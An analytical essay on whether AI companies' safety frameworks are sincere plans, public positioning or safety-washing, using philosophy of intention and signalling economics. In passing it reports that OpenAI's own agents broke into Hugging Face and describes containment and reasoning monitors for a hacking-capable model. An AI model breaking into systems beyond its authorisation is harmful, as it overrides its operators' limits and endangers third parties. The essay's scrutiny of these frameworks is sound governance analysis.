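# Whether AI company safety documents are plans or positioning

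## The documents and three ways to read them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they will keep those models from causing catastrophes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the first formal one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework. The catastrophes these documents cover include a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help, a model breaking into well-defended computer systems, and automated AI research that moves faster than anyone can assess its risks.

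Readers disagree about what these documents are. Some read them as plans that record what a company has decided to do. Others read them as statements for outside audiences that leave the company plenty of room to do something else. A harsher view is that the documents present a concern for safety that the companies' conduct does not support. Whether the measures would work is a separate question, since a company can be sincere about a plan that fails.

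### The kinds of document

The central type of document is the safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards they require. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each risk area it tracks. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sorts them into misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) in the version of its framework that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts.

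Twelve companies have such a framework, according to the newest count, in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these texts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also counted twelve in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number has not changed since the end of 2025, after more than doubling that year according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the science with advisers from 30 countries. Twenty companies have agreed to publish a framework, sixteen of them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four later. The strong developers that have not published one include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices.

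Companies also publish looser or more frequent texts. Strategy essays explain a company's thinking about safety without setting formal thresholds. In a recent one, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains why two events that summer had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Its own agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an unreleased model, Astra, was showing signs of critical hacking ability.

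Anthropic added two further types of document when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The first is a roadmap, a list of goals for better safeguards. One goal is for internal testing to find more ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and commits the company to grading itself on them openly. The second is the risk report. Every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the dangers of all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

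A system card is narrower and older. It accompanies the release of a new model and gives the results of the company's tests on it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, METR recounts that Anthropic tested how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on an open biology benchmark.

### An if-then commitment, from threshold to decision

Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, which say that if a model reaches a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. OpenAI publicly worked through one with Astra in August and September 2026.

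OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already defined a Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, but at the Critical level it requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

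OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but it acted because it could no longer show that Astra was below it.

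OpenAI then introduced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It set up monitors that read Astra's written reasoning and can trigger an interruption. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, while work that did could continue.

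The decision on release took more than three weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said a broadly available version was coming soon, while it kept the strongest cyber tools for a restricted group.

A sequence like this involves a lot of judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it decides what is sufficient. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models behind the thresholds, but the company's leadership can override the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants removed. The Astra case is decent evidence that people at OpenAI use the framework, but weak evidence of what they would have done without one, because OpenAI had just found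 an unusually capable hacking model on its servers and had other reasons to lock it down.

The strictest kind of "then" is a pause commitment, which says that training or release will stop until the required safeguards exist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with one, a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Six companies had both kinds of condition, and only Cohere had neither. This was before Anthropic gave up the general form of its pledge in February 2026.

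An escape clause lets a company set a commitment aside under stated conditions, such as a rival going ahead. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the ninth since 2023, combines a commitment to pause with an escape clause. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic, by its own judgment, no longer has a significant lead. Its reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones may set the pace. Anthropic makes only a very weak commitment for other situations, saying it would "strongly consider" pausing.

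### Three readings

On the operational reading, a document states what the company intends to do and guides its decisions. The companies are the main proponents of this reading. OpenAI described its 2025 revision as bringing "clearer operational guidance" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Anthropic (2026), announcing the rewrite of its policy, said it had wanted the original to be a forcing function, meaning a public goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. It claimed that the original policy had led it to develop better classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) to meet its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It said it had put the whole standard into force in May 2025.

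Anthropic is assessing its own work here. Still, the classifiers exist, and the post also contains admissions that have no obvious benefit for the company, such as that its capability thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

The hedged-statement reading holds that a company writes mainly for outside audiences and words the text to keep its options open. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made the point about wording in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought the 2025 version was clearly better than the old one but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found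 that vague commitments make companies' decisions hard to predict. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), when outsiders cannot compare or audit the thresholds, a developer can justify the release speed it prefers and still claim safety commitments similar to its competitors'.

Loose wording does not prove a motive, though, because a company that honestly does not know what next year's models will require would also write loosely. Anthropic gives that explanation for its own unspecific passages. The fact that some documents are openly for outsiders does not help much either. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. This could mean that the older document is the working one, but it could equally mean that OpenAI now has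 two documents for outside readers.

The third reading is that the documents are safety-washing, meaning they create an impression of safety that the company's conduct does not support. The Future of Life Institute comes close to this view in its July 2026 index, where it finds that "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It reports that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, which makes stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. The seven experts on its panel gave no company an overall grade above C+.

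This finding is more about what leaders say in public than what the frameworks contain. A company can lobby against a law while still following its own policy. To support the charge against a particular document, a critic needs to identify a specific promise and an act that breaks it.

A reader often does not have to choose one reading for a whole document. Anthropic's current policy has provisions specific enough for someone to check, such as a risk report every three to six months and unredacted copies for at least 200 employees. The second provision used to be stricter. Until July 2026, the company had to share the full text with all staff who held regular clearance. It narrowed the rule because, as the company grew, some material had become too sensitive to circulate that widely. The change weakened the commitment, but it is also what one would expect if people inside had to follow the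 rule, because a company does not need to amend a rule that everyone ignores.

Other parts of the same policy give much less support to the operational reading. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry for AI systems that might sabotage the people using them, but says it "cannot make guarantees". It also says it cannot commit to following its most ambitious recommendations on its own. These passages fit the hedged-statement reading, although a reader might also call them candid. The wording alone does not support the safety-washing reading for either group of provisions. That reading would require evidence from outside the text, such as a missed report that the company tried to hide.

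### What turns on the answer

Regulators have the most direct stake, because California and the European Union now have rules that build on these documents. California law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. An official can compare a company's conduct with its framework if the framework states definite actions, but there may be nothing to breach if it leaves each decision to the company.

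For investors, a sincere safety commitment matters because keeping it can hurt the business. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop customers' tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that means its pause commitment could lose a product launch. An insincere commitment has no such drawback at first, but it becomes a legal risk where the law requires the company to do what its document says.

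Someone considering a job at one of these companies, perhaps because of its stated concern for safety, has to judge the documents without seeing how employees use them. Some provisions concern applicants directly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees, former employees or candidates from raising safety concerns publicly, and says staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But a policy can look better on paper than it is in practice. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but said Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

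Rival companies also read the documents. Anthropic hoped that its first policy would start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy and improve on each other's safeguards, and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Under its current policy, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will match their level of risk reduction and delay its own models until it can. Competitors' frameworks are an obvious place to look for such evidence. If the competitors did not mean what they wrote, Anthropic could hold back a model to match precautions that none of them were taking.

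## What separates a plan from a signal

Anthropic cannot see what happens inside its competitors, and neither can most people who read their safety frameworks. To judge whether a company intends to do what it wrote, a reader first needs some idea of what such an intention would involve. The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention helps here, although he developed it for people rather than companies.

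### Having a plan

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, and plans as different in kind from wishes. On this theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a person's intention controls what she does, and she tends to keep it without reopening the question and to reason from it when looking for means to her ends. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) writes that earlier plans pose problems about means and filter the solutions a person will consider. For example, somebody who has decided to move house in June stops considering whether to move, looks for someone with a van, and turns down a job abroad that begins in May.

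Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that he can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. Plans have to be consistent with each other and with what the planner believes, because otherwise they are useless for coordinating anything. Similarly, a company can want both to be first to market and to test its models thoroughly. But if its schedule leaves three weeks for tests that its own staff say take ten, it does not have a plan to do both, whatever it has published.

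Some philosophers deny that there is any special requirement to keep one's intentions consistent, and hold that only reasons for acting matter. Their dispute with other philosophers is about whether an inconsistent planner is irrational. Readers of safety documents don't need to settle this, because they only need the description of what plans do.

Bratman distinguishes two senses of "plan" in a footnote. The word can mean an abstract structure, "some sort of partial function from circumstances to actions", or the state of having a plan. An if-then commitment is almost literally such a function, because it pairs levels of capability with safeguards. Anybody can write one down, but whether a company has the plan depends on what its people do with it.

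A company also has no single mind to hold an intention. The nearest equivalent is its budgets, job assignments and approval rules, together with staff who expect each other to follow them. The analogy breaks down where parts of a company disagree, but readers can look for these things.

### Predictions, aspirations, recommendations and promises

"We are going to have better safeguards next year" could be a plan or a prediction. If the safeguards don't arrive, a company that was only predicting held a mistaken belief, while one that was planning failed to do what it should have done.

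Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing you will do it, which would explain why "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. Bratman allows for more doubt, and gives the example of a man playing a difficult video game who intends to hit the target but doubts that he will. So a company can admit that its safeguards may fail and still plan to build them. When Anthropic says it "cannot make guarantees" about one of its standards, it might be expressing doubt that it will succeed or reluctance to be bound, and only the first is compatible with a firm plan.

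An aspiration is a publicly stated wish. Anthropic's roadmap goals are openly aspirational, though the company may also have plans for reaching them. A recommendation is a statement of what someone, often someone else, should do. The speaker can fully believe it without intending to be the first to act on it.

A promise gives another party a claim on the speaker. If it rains, I can drop my own plan to go running, but if I promised to run with you, I need you to let me off. A person can also make a promise without planning to keep it. Critics of safety documents often ask whether a company *promised* something, but whether the company was sincere depends on whether it planned to do it.

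### A test for a plan

Bratman's account suggests five things to look for in a sentence that is supposed to express a company's plan:

- a trigger, meaning an event or date that makes the sentence apply, described well enough for people to agree that it has happened
- an action specific enough that something would count as not doing it
- an owner, since in a company the person who writes the sentence is rarely the one who has to carry it out
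- resources, because someone who intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary has to intend the means too
- an effect on later choices, so that some options are off the table that would otherwise be open.

A reader can usually check the first three in the text, and researchers who score the wording of frameworks mostly look at these. Checking the last two requires evidence about the company. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly intelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised. If he was right, the work failed the test even though it had an owner and a public goal.

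The effect on later choices is the hardest to judge, because a sensible planner sometimes changes her mind, and her reason for doing so matters. Philosophers of intention pay special attention to resolutions made to resist a foreseen temptation. A commitment to pause is similar, since the company makes it for the moment when a capable model is ready and customers are waiting. If the company then reopens the question because customers are waiting, the commitment has had no effect. Reopening it because new research shows that the required safeguard is useless would be different. Critics of the theory also worry that intentions which resist reconsideration could make people insensitive to changing moral reasons.

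A sentence from Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, does well on this test. The company sorts models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher numbers for greater danger. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the policy's undertaking to "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The trigger is reaching ASL-3 and the action is writing a definition, so an outsider can check both. The only owner named is "we". Anthropic names no resources, but a definition mainly takes staff time. The sentence also limits a later choice, because Anthropic should not reach ASL-3 with ASL-4 still undefined. Because the commitment is this specific, the post can accuse Anthropic of backing away from it, and readers can check that claim against dates and texts.

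The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. This sentence uses the word "intend" but is much weaker as a plan. The new regulations would only end the arrangement, and nobody is assigned to decide which regulations are similar enough. The sentence requires no new action, makes no single company responsible and commits no resources. A company that withdrew could say that it had intended to stay when it signed. However, the sentence only covers how long the commitments last, and the commitments themselves might be closer to a plan.

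The third example comes from one developer's statement, which *AI labs' statements on governance* quotes at length: "we see a role for ourselves and other companies to make voluntary commitments". The developer is making a recommendation to companies, including itself. Nothing about the statement is insincere, but it isn't a plan, because it has no trigger and the action it proposes is to make commitments later. Calling it a broken promise would misread it as badly as citing it as proof of action.

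### Cheap talk

The test shows whether a sentence could express a plan, but not whether to believe the company. A company could write five excellent elements into a policy and ignore them all. Economists have studied the closely related question of when a listener should believe someone who knows more than she does and wants something from her.

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with private information who can say anything to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The main result is that the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and says only which range the truth falls in. The messages can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's preferences are closer.

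A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, while the company wants them 0.1 lighter. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants.

The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because a company whose true figure was 0.6 would report 0.5. But she can trust a vaguer report, in which the company says "moderate" if the danger is below 0.7 and "severe" if it is above. On hearing "moderate", the regulator sets restrictions at 0.35, the average of that range. On hearing "severe", she sets them at 0.85. A company at exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which it says. Companies below 0.7 prefer to say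 "moderate" and those above it prefer to say "severe", so they tell the truth even though nobody checks.

If the company wanted restrictions lighter by 0.25 or more, there would be no such dividing line. It would say "moderate" at every level of danger, and the regulator would learn nothing. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, covers two extremes, showing that there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, and that talk is worthless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

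The interests of AI companies and the public partly overlap. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they differ over how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one. In that situation, an honest company may be vague partly because readers wouldn't believe a more precise statement. It may also be vague because it is uncertain about future AI models. A vague statement can still carry some information. But readers have reason to discount a company's statements most heavily on subjects where its interests differ most from theirs, such as whether a finished product is safe enough to sell.

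Companies can't lie freely in much of what they publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between messages the sender can freely lie in and messages the receiver can verify, where the sender can withhold information but not lie. "We take safety seriously" is close to the first end, while "We will publish a risk report within six months" is much closer to the second, at least after six months, when readers can check whether the company published the report.

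### Costly signals

The other way to be believed is to do something that a pretender would not do. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied this in hiring, where employers can't see how productive an applicant will be but can see his education. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of schooling costs the first group 1 and the second group a half, because the second group finds schooling easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *r* units of schooling and 1 to everybody else.

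Either kind of worker earns 1 without schooling. If the employer requires an amount of schooling *r*, a less productive worker who gets it nets 2 − *r*, so he stays out of school if *r* is more than 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − *r*/2, so he goes to school if *r* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though schooling in this example teaches nobody anything. Raising the requirement within that range leaves the productive workers with less and gives the employer no extra information.

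Spence's critical assumption is that a signal costs less for people who have the quality the employer wants. If it costs everyone the same, however expensive it is, everyone makes the same choice and the employer cannot tell them apart.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that wants people to believe it is serious about safety. Suppose a signal would bring it a gain of 5 in trust, recruits and goodwill from regulators. A sincere firm has to give up 2 to send the signal, and an insincere firm has to give up 8. The sincere firm sends it and ends up 3 ahead. The insincere firm would end up 3 behind, so it doesn't send it, and an observer who sees the signal knows the firm is sincere. If each firm has to give up only 1, both send the signal and end up 4 ahead, and the observer can't tell which is sincere.

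She also learns nothing if the signal costs both firms 8, because then neither sends it. The signal separates the firms only while the reward is greater than the sincere firm's cost and smaller than the insincere firm's. If the reward for looking safe rises from 5 to 9, the insincere firm gains 1 by sending the signal, and she can no longer tell the firms apart. So when the market for trustworthy AI grows, old signals of trustworthiness may need replacing.

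A safety measure may be a greater burden to an insincere firm than to a sincere one. A sincere firm wants the safeguard anyway, which offsets part of the burden, while a firm that expects to break its word also expects to be punished for it. Part of that punishment is damage to its reputation. Spence set reputation aside because most job seekers enter the market too rarely to become known for honest signalling. AI companies repeatedly publish documents and release models, so they have more to lose from a false statement than a job seeker does.

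### "Decoding Intentions"

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these ideas to AI in an October 2023 paper, *Decoding Intentions*. Helen Toner, one of its authors, was also on OpenAI's board. The paper was mainly for policymakers trying to read the intentions of governments and companies. Its vocabulary draws on the study of conflict between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that a lack of credible signals can lead to war.

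CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down, and it distinguishes four mechanisms. A sender ties its hands by making a public commitment, such as a pledge to test its models. It incurs sunk costs at the start, for instance by building test facilities. It incurs installment costs later, for instance through continuing verification. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can offset them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

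This definition is wider than Spence's, and the difference matters most for tied hands. A pledge costs almost nothing to publish, and a company is penalized only if it breaks the pledge and gets caught. Suppose that getting caught would mean a loss of 20, again an invented figure, and that making the pledge would bring a gain of 5. A company that means to break the pledge and expects a 40% chance of discovery faces an expected loss of 8, so it won't make the pledge. If it expects a 5% chance, its expected loss is 1, so it will. The credibility of a public commitment therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can check it.

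The paper compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received it well. Toner and her co-authors thought it was less successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model its customers already used widely, but the paper linked the launch to other companies rushing and cutting corners. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. The paper treated the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an installment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible.

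The comparison is reasonable, since a system card costs much less than a delayed product. But the Claude case is weaker than it looks, because an outside reader can't see what the delay cost Anthropic or what other reasons it had for waiting. A company that was short of computing power or unsure of its product might also have waited. By Spence's standard, the delay is informative only if waiting would have cost an insincere company in Anthropic's position more than it cost Anthropic. That is plausible, since such a company would have put no value on slowing the race, but the paper's argument depends on this assumption, and a skeptic could reject it.

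Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the paper for other reasons. Futurism, citing a New York Times report, describes an email in which he reprimanded Toner and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. The board dismissed Altman in November, but he returned within days and Toner left the board. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, a source told The New Yorker that Altman had played directors against each other to force her out over the paper.

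It is unclear how much the paper contributed to Altman's dismissal. Columbia Journalism Review presented the clash as one of several theories. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), thought the paper was a pretext for trying to remove Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority and then control over who joined the board. After leaving the board, Toner said it had not acted out of a desire to slow OpenAI down (Robison, 2023).

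The dispute suggests that Altman cared how regulators might read a comparison between OpenAI and a rival. It reveals little about whether he was sincere about safety, because a sincere chief executive and a cynical one would both have resented an assessment they thought unfair.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

The standard measure of how far a fact supports one reading over another is the likelihood ratio. It is the estimated probability of the fact if the first reading were true, divided by its estimated probability if the second were true. A reader multiplies her initial odds between the two readings by this ratio to get her new odds. Spence describes hiring in much the same way, with an employer revising her estimate of what an applicant can do after seeing his education.

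The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a reader gives the operational reading a 20% chance and the hedged-statement reading 80%, or odds of 1 to 4 for the operational reading.

Suppose a reader thinks a company is 95% likely to publish a safety framework whether it is responsible or only wants to look responsible. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so learning that the company has published one shouldn't change her view of which it is. The same goes for an expensive launch event or a preface about the gravity of the moment.

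Then she learns that the company delayed a profitable product for two months because its own tests had crossed a capability threshold, though no law or customer demanded it. She thinks this was 30% likely on the operational reading and 3% likely on the other. Because the delay was ten times likelier on the operational reading, her odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. Only this ratio affects her odds, so it doesn't matter that the delay was unlikely on both readings.

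Now suppose she had looked for such a delay and found none. That result was 70% likely on the operational reading and 97% likely on the other, so the ratio is about 0.72 and her 20% falls to about 15%. The absence of a costly act is weak evidence when a sincere company would rarely have needed to take one. It is stronger evidence if thresholds have been crossed repeatedly and the company still hasn't acted.

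The same method works for all three readings. Suppose she starts with 30% on the operational reading, 50% on the hedged-statement reading and 20% on safety-washing, and thinks the delay was 3% likely under each of the last two. After learning of the delay, her probabilities should be about 81%, 14% and 5%. The odds between the second and third readings are still 5 to 2, because the delay was equally likely under both. To tell those two apart, she would need a different kind of fact, such as evidence that the company knew its public claims were false.

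Nobody has measured these likelihoods, and committed critics and defenders will choose different ones. Writing them down still helps, because each side has to state what it would expect to see if the other were right. A critic who treats a published framework as window dressing, and would have treated a missing one as recklessness, has to admit that publication isn't evidence for either reading. It is best to choose the numbers before learning the facts, because almost anything a company does looks typical to someone who already distrusts it.

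Another common mistake is counting the same fact twice. If five companies publish frameworks in response to the same request at a summit, a reader can't multiply five likelihood ratios as though each company had decided independently. A dramatic event can also be only modest evidence. OpenAI had reasons to lock down Astra with or without a framework, so the likelihood ratio for the claim that the framework guided the decision is above 1, but perhaps not far above.

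### Plans that work by being seen

Some plans only work if other people know about them, which is a good objection to setting plans against signals. Bratman counts coordination with others among the benefits of planning, and nobody can coordinate with a plan they have never heard of. A company might be willing to slow down if its rivals did the same, and might publish its conditions so that they could join it. Brundage argues for this kind of visibility in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Competitors want to know that others are taking precautions, because then they don't have to cut corners to keep up.

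*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends examining what a statement does within a community as well as what its words mean. On this view, a company's safety framework can change how other companies behave even if the company adopted it for the sake of its reputation.

As the objection says, a document can be both a plan and a signal, so some popular evidence is much weaker than people think. Timing a framework for a summit, or writing it in language regulators like, shows that a company wanted an audience, but a company with a serious plan for an industry-wide slowdown would want one too.

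But the readings still differ on whether the text guides the company's later choices, and the objection doesn't settle that. If a company benefits from a plan because others see it, the company has a reason to publish the plan without carrying it out. The philosopher David Gauthier, quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2022), considered the general problem of a person who gains by committing herself to an action that will not be her best option when the time comes. He thought it rational to make and keep such a commitment, provided that keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made it.

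Suppose a company announces that it will pause at a certain threshold, and a rival slows down in response. The company gains 5 from the rival's slowdown. When the company reaches the threshold, it would lose 3 by pausing. It would do better to carry on, since the rival has already slowed. By Gauthier's standard it should still pause, because it would end up 2 ahead of where it would have been with no commitment. If it would lose 7 by pausing, it would end up 2 behind, and by Gauthier's standard it would no longer have to pause.

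This gives a company a legitimate reason to include an escape clause. If it expects to lose 3 by pausing in some situations and 7 in others, it can sincerely commit to pausing only in the first kind. Anthropic's condition that it must have a significant lead can work this way, since a company loses less by pausing when no rival is close behind. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it still has the lead. A rival that can't predict that decision has less reason to slow down, so the commitment is no longer worth 5.

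## The charge of safety-washing

A sincere commitment can include an escape clause, but a critic may suspect that a company added one so it could look careful without giving anything up. Critics usually call this safety-washing. The term has several senses, and some are much milder accusations than others.

### Where the word comes from

Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He modelled it on greenwashing, in which companies mislead people about how environmentally friendly they are. His example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on maintaining it and many millions on television advertisements about it. (He got this from a book, and only confirmed for himself that the preserve and the advertisements exist.)

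For AI, Scholl pointed to a new company that was training models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project did more harm than good, but he hadn't spoken to anyone there and said he might be missing something.

Lizka Vaintrob published *Beware safety-washing* on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, and noted that she had found the LessWrong post only after drafting her own. She defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. For example, a company might start a safety team and feature it in the media but give it little power, or pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient. She worried that people would take jobs at harmful companies without realising it, and that a company that gets credit for safety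 anyway has less reason to work on it.

The idea is older than either post. A commenter on Scholl's post remembered hearing "safety-washing" a lot while working in AI ethics in 2018. "Ethics-washing" was also in use that year, and Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in May. Wagner complained that ethics had become an easy alternative to regulation. He described a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who told a conference how ethically the company was acting, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with DeepMind without a legal basis.

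This accusation differs from Vaintrob's because talk about ethics can displace a law even if the speakers are sincere. As a remedy, Wagner lists six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, including independent external oversight, transparent decisions and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. An outsider can look for most of these without judging the motives of the company's leaders.

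"AI washing" sounds similar but means exaggerating how much AI a company or its products use, according to *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026). A company could do this without mentioning safety.

### Capability gains presented as safety progress

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in a narrower, technical sense to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, follow general ability.

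The researchers first collected the scores of several dozen language models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across the models. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the ability tests. They then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed.

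The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81% for a version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. Ability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other, so these two safety tests look a lot like ability tests. Their correlations are high, but comparing them with the 68% figure slightly overstates the similarity, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a combination of many tests than with any single one.

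On some other safety tests, more capable models did worse. They were more sycophantic, repeating back the user's own opinion more often (a correlation of −67%), and scored lower on a benchmark that penalises knowledge useful for biological weapons (−88%). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks inadvertently measure general capability.

A company that reports a higher TruthfulQA score for its new model may be telling the truth, and the model may be safer in some uses. The complaint is that the score would probably have risen without extra work on safety, so it isn't evidence of such work. Ren and colleagues say that people can exploit this ambiguity "intentionally or not". Of the causes they suggest, only public relations resembles Vaintrob's accusation. The others are researchers seeking grants and a habit of labelling whatever a safety team publishes as safety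 research.

The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones. Their finding also applies more to system cards than to safety frameworks, because under a framework a more capable model moves closer to a capability threshold and so looks more dangerous.

### What the accuser has to show

Suppose a critic says that a particular safety document is safety-washing, and means this as an accusation of bad faith. I.e. she isn't only saying that the document has a misleading effect. She needs to show that:

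- the document gives readers a favourable impression of the company's safety work
- the company's conduct falls short of that impression
- the company benefits from the impression
- the people responsible for the document knew about the gap, or didn't care whether there was one.

The benefit is usually easy to show, since nearly any company gains from looking safe. Most of the difficulty is in the last condition. Without it, the charge would also cover a company that was too optimistic, or one that faithfully carried out a plan that was never good enough. Indifference has to count as well as knowledge, because otherwise a press office could escape the charge by never asking the engineers whether a safeguard exists. (Laws against deceptive statements have their own tests for this.)

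Many people use the word more loosely. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels are a standard example of greenwashing, yet Scholl himself thought that people who earnestly care about the environment put up some of them. This looser usage is fine for describing an effect on readers, but it doesn't justify calling anyone dishonest.

A company might announce in January that it will publish a risk report by June, then publish it in September. It has fallen short of the favourable impression it created, but so far the report is only late. The case would be different if staff had told managers in April that June was impossible, and the company had still assured journalists in May that everything was on schedule. The evidence of safety-washing would then be what the company said after it knew, and the missed date by itself would add little.

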